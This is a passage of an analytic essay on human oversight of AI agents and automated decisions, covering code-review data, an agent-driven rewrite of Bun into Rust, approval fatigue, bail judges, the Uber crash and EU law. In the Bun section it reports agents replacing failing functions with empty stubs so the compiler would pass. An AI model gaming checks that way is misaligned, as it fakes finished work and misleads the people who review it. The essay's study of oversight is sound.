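| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
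| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers covered many of these, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company's target also counted merges, which gave staff a reason to approve pull requests.

After the target came in, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merge, so reviewers were not treating the AI's work more lightly. By contrast, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, the share of pull requests that people reviewed was lower for AI pull requests than for others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed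 the gap, so it may come from a few prolific people.

The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), developers merged agents' pull requests faster on average than people's, perhaps because the agents had narrower tasks, but they commented more on requests from four of the five agents. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed, without explicit review, most pull requests that people wrote with AI. "Closed" can mean merged or rejected, so this doesn't show that developers accepted the work.

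### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. The agents took 11 days to do work that Sumner estimates would have taken a small team a year.

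The resulting pull request added more than a million lines. At ten lines a minute, a person would need about 1,670 hours to read it, or some 42 working weeks. Sumner instead checked the process that produced the code. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of code, two more instances of Claude looked for faults and another fixed them. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. They once caught code that compiled cleanly but would have freed the same memory twice.

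Once the code was in place, the agents worked through about 16,000 errors reported by the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Some agents replaced troublesome functions with empty ones that compiled but did nothing, so Sumner changed the instructions to stop this. The agents then ran Bun's existing test suite, which makes a million checks, and in two days cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23. Eventually the tests passed on all six platforms Bun supports.

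Claude Code has run on the new version since 17 June, and Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as writing that "barely anyone noticed". Willison found signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code, which confirms that Anthropic is using it but not that it works as well as Sumner reports. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of the company's unreleased models for much of the work.

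A translated program is also unusually easy to check. Reviewers usually have nothing to compare a new program's output with, but here they have the old program, which already does what the new one should. The tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, and could run on both versions.

### Where people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use its agents. It covers tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People intervened at least once in more than half of those that agents completed successfully in the six months before the September report. An intervention could be a short hint or a rescue, so the figure doesn't show how much of the agents' work people changed.

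Anthropic reports that Claude Code succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions on its most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. This looks better than OpenAI's result, but the tasks and measures differ. Both companies published their own figures and used an AI system to classify the sessions.

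People outside those companies judged the agents' work in Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question concerned the personas that language models take on, and the other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

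They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had found the literature, repaired their computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. They had also proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets. Both agents finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. Their papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

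Kirgis and colleagues had asked collaborators for predictions beforehand, and 9 of 11 expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents handled nearly all of them. The authors were impressed by that part of the work and found a few minor results interesting, but they did not accept the conclusions.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost all the same failings, so they are less likely to be due to one model or its set-up. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

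### Whether acceptance follows checkability

These cases suggest that people accept an agent's work when they can check it with little effort. Two results from Anthropic suggest the same. In one test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, and the code must still pass fixed correctness checks. A Claude model from April 2026 made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

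The other was a research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, and agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time.

| Work | What it had to satisfy | Result |
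|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | A timer and correctness checks | About 52 times faster |
| Supervising a stronger model | A score fixed in advance | 97% of the gap closed |
| Translating Bun | A compiler and existing tests | In use |
| Two open research questions | The judgement of experts | Both rejected |

The second and fourth rows are both AI research, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. But the successes all come from Anthropic or one of its employees, while outsiders chose and graded the failures. The agents may also have done better work when they had a score to aim at, because they could see the result of each attempt and try again. People would then be accepting the work because it was better rather than because it was easier to check. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give people work of equal quality, with and without tests, and see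 how much of each they accept.

Formal proofs are the most checkable kind of work. A proof-checking program confirms that every step follows from the rules, so a mathematician can accept a long proof without reading it, provided that the program is reliable and the theorem as written is the one she meant. She still has to decide whether the theorem was worth proving. Like an optimisation model, an automatic proof check or test covers only what somebody wrote down, which is why the agents could satisfy the compiler with empty functions. The method that closed 97 per cent of the gap also did not transfer cleanly to the larger models Anthropic uses in its products.

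When people must rely on judgement, a single acceptance is weak evidence of quality. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which a leading AI conference sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second attempt. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those that are accepted. If ten poor papers each have a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will be accepted.

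Anthropic tested Claude's judgement by giving it the record of a research session up to some point and asking what to do next. Another Claude model, given the session's outcome, compared the answer with what the researcher had done. When the researcher had been about to take a wrong turn, the best model's suggestion beat what the researcher had done 64 per cent of the time. When the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20 per cent of the time. A researcher in the middle of a session doesn't know which situation she is in, so she can't use these figures to decide when to take the suggestion.

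Checkability explains less about the company that He and colleagues studied. Developers there kept merging most pull requests as human review fell, although automated review expanded at the same time. People can also accept work they haven't checked, especially when approving it is much quicker than reading it. How easily work can be checked may therefore be a better guide to whether accepting it is safe than to whether people will accept it.

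### Four hundred requests a day

An agent that takes actions may ask for permission before each one. Suppose the planner's agents send her 400 requests a day. Answering them would take her 200 minutes at 30 seconds each, or 20 hours at three minutes each. If she did nothing else for eight hours, she would have 72 seconds for each request.

Users then tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". This would be hard to detect from an approval rate. If eight of the 400 requests are harmful, she would approve 98 per cent by stopping exactly those and 100 per cent by approving everything unread. Someone who turns the requests off may still oversee the agent by watching its work and interrupting when something looks wrong, which could protect the factory better than hurriedly answering 400 requests.

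She could also read selectively. In her two hours a day for requests, she could spend three minutes on 18 of them and ten seconds on each of the others. That helps only if she can recognise the important ones in ten seconds, or if a program sorts them for her, as under a deferral rule. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Babak Hodjat of the technology company Cognizant describes a move towards such sorting. Staff there sign off on agents' transactions according to legal, regulatory or ethical criteria. As the company comes to trust the agents, it lets them settle more cases alone, and in some cases a second agent decides when to call in a person.

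Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the person all the changes together. The planner could judge the new schedule along with the emails that depend on it, instead of approving each email separately. But this suits only actions that she can still undo or hold back, so the agent would have to wait for her review before sending the emails.

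Automated reviewers save time but miss many bugs. Anthropic examined past incidents on its website and estimated that a Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third would have been a gain. The company says human review has become a new bottleneck as it produces more code.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

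Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with AI agents makes people worse at reviewing what the agents do. If they are right, giving reviewers more time would not be enough. Developers can't test in advance everything an agent might do, so somebody has to watch for mistakes as it works. That person needs to know the task well, keep track of what the agent is doing and think critically about it, but she gets less practice at all three the more she leaves to the agent. Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's account of industrial operators to people who supervise agents, and add that newcomers may never acquire the skills.

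They also describe how training could make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. A tired user may approve a doubtful plan because it reads well, when an attentive user would not. If a tired user's approval counts the same as an attentive user's, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends it, and these make the next user less careful.

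To interrupt the cycle, Mitchell and colleagues propose that users record their own view before seeing the agent's, and regularly do the underlying task without AI. They suggest that organisations rotate staff, plant errors to test reviewers, and have work approved by someone who doesn't benefit from its approval. They also suggest tracking how long each review takes, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adjust how long they spend to suit the measure.

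They answer three objections to their argument. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise while it carries on working. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt, because the systems are changing so quickly. That reply also weakens their own case, because findings about skills lost with last year's systems may not hold for next year's.

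The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but point out that explanations can be wrong or anchor users' judgment, and that no interface stops people getting tired after hours of approvals. The third objection is that better training will make agents reliable enough to work without oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that users' approval is a poor guide to whether the training has worked.

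Their evidence does not fully support the central claim. It includes developers' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged, and early measurements of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither compares how many of an agent's errors people catch before and after months of overseeing it. The study of endoscopists who got worse at working without AI is a closer parallel, but it was also observational.

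Workload could produce much of the same behaviour. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. One would expect this if she were as skilled as before but had twice as many requests. If workload is the cause, the company needs to send her fewer requests or hire more reviewers, and exercises to maintain her skills would take up time she doesn't have.

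Over the past year, Anthropic's staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often. The company treats this as a sign that Claude is improving, but it could also mean that the staff have become less critical, which Mitchell and colleagues would want to check. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

Sumner's project gives some support to the worry about newcomers. He had written the first version of Bun by hand, and its tests existed before the agents began the translation, so he could recognise a bad workaround and knew which tests to trust. Someone who takes over the project in five years may have written very little of its code.

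A company could find out which problem it has by dividing its reviewers into three groups. It would give one group fewer requests, have another regularly do the work without AI, and leave the third as it was. After several months, it could plant the same errors in the work each group reviews and count how many each group catches.

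## Who answers for the decision in law and in organisations

A reviewer who has the time and skill to check a machine's answer still has to think about what will happen to her if the decision goes wrong. She can point to the machine's recommendation afterwards if she followed it, but has only her own reasons to offer if she overrode it. This can change what she decides even when the recommendation adds nothing to what she already knows about the case.

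### Kentucky's bail judges

In June 2011, Kentucky introduced a policy recommending that judges not set money bail for defendants whose predicted risk of pretrial misconduct was low or moderate. It made no such recommendation for defendants with high predicted risk. Albright compared how decisions changed for the two groups. Judges could already see each defendant's predicted risk before the policy, and the method of calculating it stayed the same, so a judge who already used the predictions, and cared only about them, had no reason to become more lenient.

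She would have had a reason if the recommendation protected her from blame. In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge releases a defendant without money bail if

*pc* < *d*,

where *p* is the chance of misconduct, *c* is what misconduct would cost the judge, including the blame, and *d* is the cost, in her view, of setting money bail. Suppose *c* is 10 and *d* is 2. She is then lenient as long as the chance of misconduct is below 20 per cent. If she can say afterwards that she followed official advice, *c* might fall to 7. She would then be lenient up to about 29 per cent, with no change in her view of any defendant.

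Lenient decisions rose by about 50 per cent for defendants with low or moderate risk. The predictions may explain part of this rise, because the policy also obliged judges to consider them. To estimate how often judges had ignored the predictions before the policy, Albright compared decisions on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The comparison suggests that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 per cent, Albright estimates that the recommendations alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whom judges could easily recognise as low-risk without a prediction.

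Albright concludes only that the results are consistent with the recommendation reducing the consequences judges face for mistakes. A judge might also follow a recommendation to save time, or because she thinks it shows what the court system expects. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying whether the public would later learn of the recommendation. If blame matters, judges should follow the recommendation more often when the public will see it.

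Whoever wrote the Kentucky recommendation also gained a good deal of authority. The same predictions could have supported recommending leniency only for low-risk defendants. The officials who drew the line between moderate and high risk influenced many cases without deciding any of them. Advice to detain people could presumably protect harsh judges in the same way.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control over the machine. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human operator takes the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact and protects the driver. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, uses the idea to warn organisations against adding a person just to deflect accountability.

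In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the crash from the investigators' report. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, and the Uber employee at the wheel had nothing to do but watch. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Because nobody had programmed it to recognise a person crossing the road away from a crossing, it spent 4.1 seconds classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react.

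The driver was looking down, reportedly at a programme on her phone. She was partly to blame, because she would have had much longer than 0.2 seconds to react if she had been watching the road. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, and investigators also criticised the company's safety culture. Chiodo and colleagues object that criminal liability fell on her rather than on the company. They sort the ways such arrangements fail into five groups, and human error belongs to only one of them: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressures.

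The cases of the judges and the driver seem to show opposite effects. The recommendation protected the judges from blame because they could show that they had followed official advice, whereas the driver protected the company because her job was to catch the machine's mistakes and she missed one. Many reviewers are in both positions at once. A benefits officer may approve a machine's recommendation because that seems safer than overriding it, and then take the blame for approving it. Her expectations probably depend on how her employer treated the last colleague in that situation.

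### Decisions that only look human

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

Green (2022) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a rule on "solely" automated decisions, read literally, no longer applies once any person is nominally involved. An organisation could therefore avoid the rule by adding a reviewer who approves everything. Regulators have tried to prevent this. Under European guidance, oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the British regulator has said that Article 22 still applies to a decision that somebody has "rubber-stamped".

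In 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks used in deciding whether to lend. The court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A bank employee's signature on the loan decision therefore doesn't necessarily prevent the score from counting as one. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority, but the agency could have real authority through its score. Without such a ruling, the agency might tell a rejected applicant that it had only supplied a number, and the bank might say that it couldn't explain the number.

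It is harder to establish how heavily someone relies on a score. According to TechDispatch, an external audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. The officers, like the judge in Dane County, might often have reached the same conclusion without seeing the system's answer, so they may not have relied on it as heavily as that figure suggests. An organisation that wants to show that its staff really decide would have to record what they decide without the score, at least in a sample of cases.

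### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates the design of the machine as well as its use. *Article 14* requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The law firm activemind.legal and the guide published by SAIG set out what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
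- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or something similar.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. Under the text reproduced by DATUREX, nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work.

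Article 14 has not yet taken effect. It was to apply from August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it. The new dates are in the amended *Article 113*, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives examples of the systems they cover:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act | Recruitment, credit scoring, courts | 2 December 2027 |
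| Regulated products and their safety parts | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before these dates come under the Act only if somebody significantly changes their design afterwards, although separate terms apply to systems meant for public authorities. A company could therefore buy recruitment software in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying to it.

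The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, but the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, lets the Commission limit the requirement for some products if other EU safety law protects people at least as well. The text also softens a general duty to train staff, so that organisations must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations using high-risk systems must still ensure that the people overseeing them are competent.

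Most decision aids will never come under Article 14. The tyre factory's schedule for its machines would probably fall outside it, though software that allocated tasks to individual workers might be covered. A developer can also provide everything on the list without anyone using it, for example because a manager has told an employee not to press the stop button. Chiodo and colleagues also complain that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies which arrangements of people and machines count as "meaningful" or "effective".

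### Green's objections

Green doubts that better wording would help. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight. His first objection is that people can't do what these policies require. They miss machines' errors and override good advice, as people did in many of the experiments described earlier. He also cites police in London, who judged a facial-recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were.

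His second objection is that the policies make faulty tools acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing because the judges kept their discretion. Northpointe, which developed one of the scoring tools, acknowledged that the tool could make mistakes and wrote that staff should use their professional judgement to override it. The developer can then sell a flawed tool, the agency can adopt it, and both can blame the official who failed to correct it.

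The first objection is too strong as a general claim. Call workers in Allegheny County caught many of the machine's errors, as Green acknowledges, and some of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did better than the algorithm. The second objection is more troubling because it could hold even if some reviewers are good at their jobs. Green's documents show that courts and developers used human discretion to justify the tools, but not that the tools would have been rejected without it.

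Green proposes moving the scrutiny earlier. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable, and give evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Adding a human reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it is untrustworthy or violates basic rights.

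This would have raised some useful questions with the agencies early enough for the answers to matter. But the reviewers could end up like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss, approving long documents that only the agency understands. A trial before adoption also can't show how staff will behave after two years of using the tool. And if officials working without a machine face no comparable review, an agency may keep a worse process because it is older.

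### The unusual case and the right to an answer

A defender of human oversight can reply that average accuracy is the wrong test. Suppose a program stops a benefit when a claimant's recorded income is higher than their declared income. It is right for 995 of 1,000 claimants and wrong for five, whose employers filed the wrong figures. An official who can override the program can help those five, even if she would get some of the other 995 wrong. Green himself makes the underlying argument that officials need discretion because no rule anticipates every situation.

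The reply supports a narrower power than many policies grant. To help the five, the official needs to be able to act on facts the program lacks. She doesn't need to approve all 1,000 decisions, and doing so would leave her less time for the five. She also has to find them, and the claimants are more likely than she is to know that the figures are wrong. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on oversight for focusing on the professional who uses the system and neglecting the person it affects. A right to appeal partly corrects this, but Green notes that it puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal. The agency could instead show claimants the figures before acting on them, and keep paying them until an official has reviewed any objection.

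Another reply is that people are owed an accurate decision and someone who answers for it. A claimant who loses her income can reasonably want somebody to give her reasons, listen to her objection and take responsibility if the decision was wrong. A program that is slightly more accurate than an official does not provide this.

This argument convinces me that someone should answer for the decision, but it does not follow that it should be the official who pressed the button. The head of the agency, who chose the program, and whoever set the rule for stopping payments may be better placed to answer for the five mistakes than an official who had two minutes for each case. Green's written justification would also be a way of answering, since it would record who wanted the tool and why.

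### Matching responsibility to control

TechDispatch describes twelve common assumptions about human oversight as flawed. Among them are that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it, that the person has the authority to decide, and that she can make up for the system's defects. The report suggests that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, an organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. It offers no legal interpretation, and its examples were selected to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often oversight works.

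Between 2014 and 2019, job centres in Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the right to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. It would be unfair to hold an adviser in such an office responsible for a wrong category merely because the rules allowed her to correct it.

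Chiodo and colleagues offer a way to describe how much control a person has. They borrow from the theory of computation, in which a program can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. What matters is whether her answer can change the result, other than by stopping the program. They distinguish three arrangements, which might look like this in the tyre factory:

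| Arrangement | What the planner can do | What she can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the schedule run or stop it | Failing to stop it when she had time and a clear warning |
| Endpoint action | Choose one of five finished schedules | Her choice, given what she knew about the five |
| Involved interaction | Answer questions and change the plan as the program builds it | Her own answers and changes |

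The last column applies their distinction to blame and is not part of their theory. In each row, the developer would still answer for faults in the program, and the factory for the data and working conditions.

The name "trivial monitoring" understates the importance of the first arrangement, since stopping a machine can save a life, as Chiodo and colleagues accept. Their categories describe what a person could do rather than what she does. A planner who always picks the first of five schedules without reading the others has only a formal choice. Chiodo and colleagues interpret the SCHUFA ruling in a similar way, saying that the court treated a final human choice as little more than monitoring.

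They favour involved interaction because each question reveals something about how the program is working. But they argue that it makes responsibility harder to trace, because the result depends on a long chain of human and machine steps. They call this trade-off unavoidable. Good records could reduce it in some cases. If the factory's program always gives the same output for the same input, an investigator can run it again without the planner's third instruction and see whether the late order would still have been late. This works less well if her fourth instruction depended on how the program responded to the third.

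When nobody can trace the cause of a harm, courts could divide the liability. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament reversed the rule for mesothelioma through the Compensation Act 2006, which let victims recover the full amount from any one of the employers. Under a proportional rule, someone harmed by a machine-assisted decision would likewise receive less than the full amount if the developer had gone bankrupt.

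### What an organisation has to grant

A reviewer has real authority only if her employer gives her enough time to use it. An official with 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, she can check 16, and her employer should decide openly which 16 and take responsibility for the rest. Targets can still leave her too little time. TechDispatch reports that staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, processed many notices without proper review because management valued volume over accuracy.

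The official also needs information besides the machine's conclusion, such as the original records that the call workers in Allegheny County could open, because someone who sees only the score can only agree with it or guess.

Training should include examples of the system failing. TechDispatch cites research in which people who had seen failures during training showed less automation bias. The trial in Pakistan, however, suggests that training alone is not enough. Staff also need to know what counts as a good reason to override the system, which the Polish advisers were never clearly told.

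Freedom from punishment for a reasoned override may be the hardest thing to grant. A manager can promise it and still make overriding more burdensome than accepting, for example by requiring a written explanation only when staff disagree with the machine. Also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances would make the burden more equal. The manager should judge an override by what the official knew at the time. If she continued a benefit because an employer had confirmed an error in its figures, her decision was sound even if the employer later turned out to be mistaken.

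An organisation can protect staff from punishment for overriding the machine and still limit when they may do so. If its records show that officials' overrides worsen results in one type of case, it can withdraw the right to override in those cases and explain why, without disciplining anyone who used that right in good faith.
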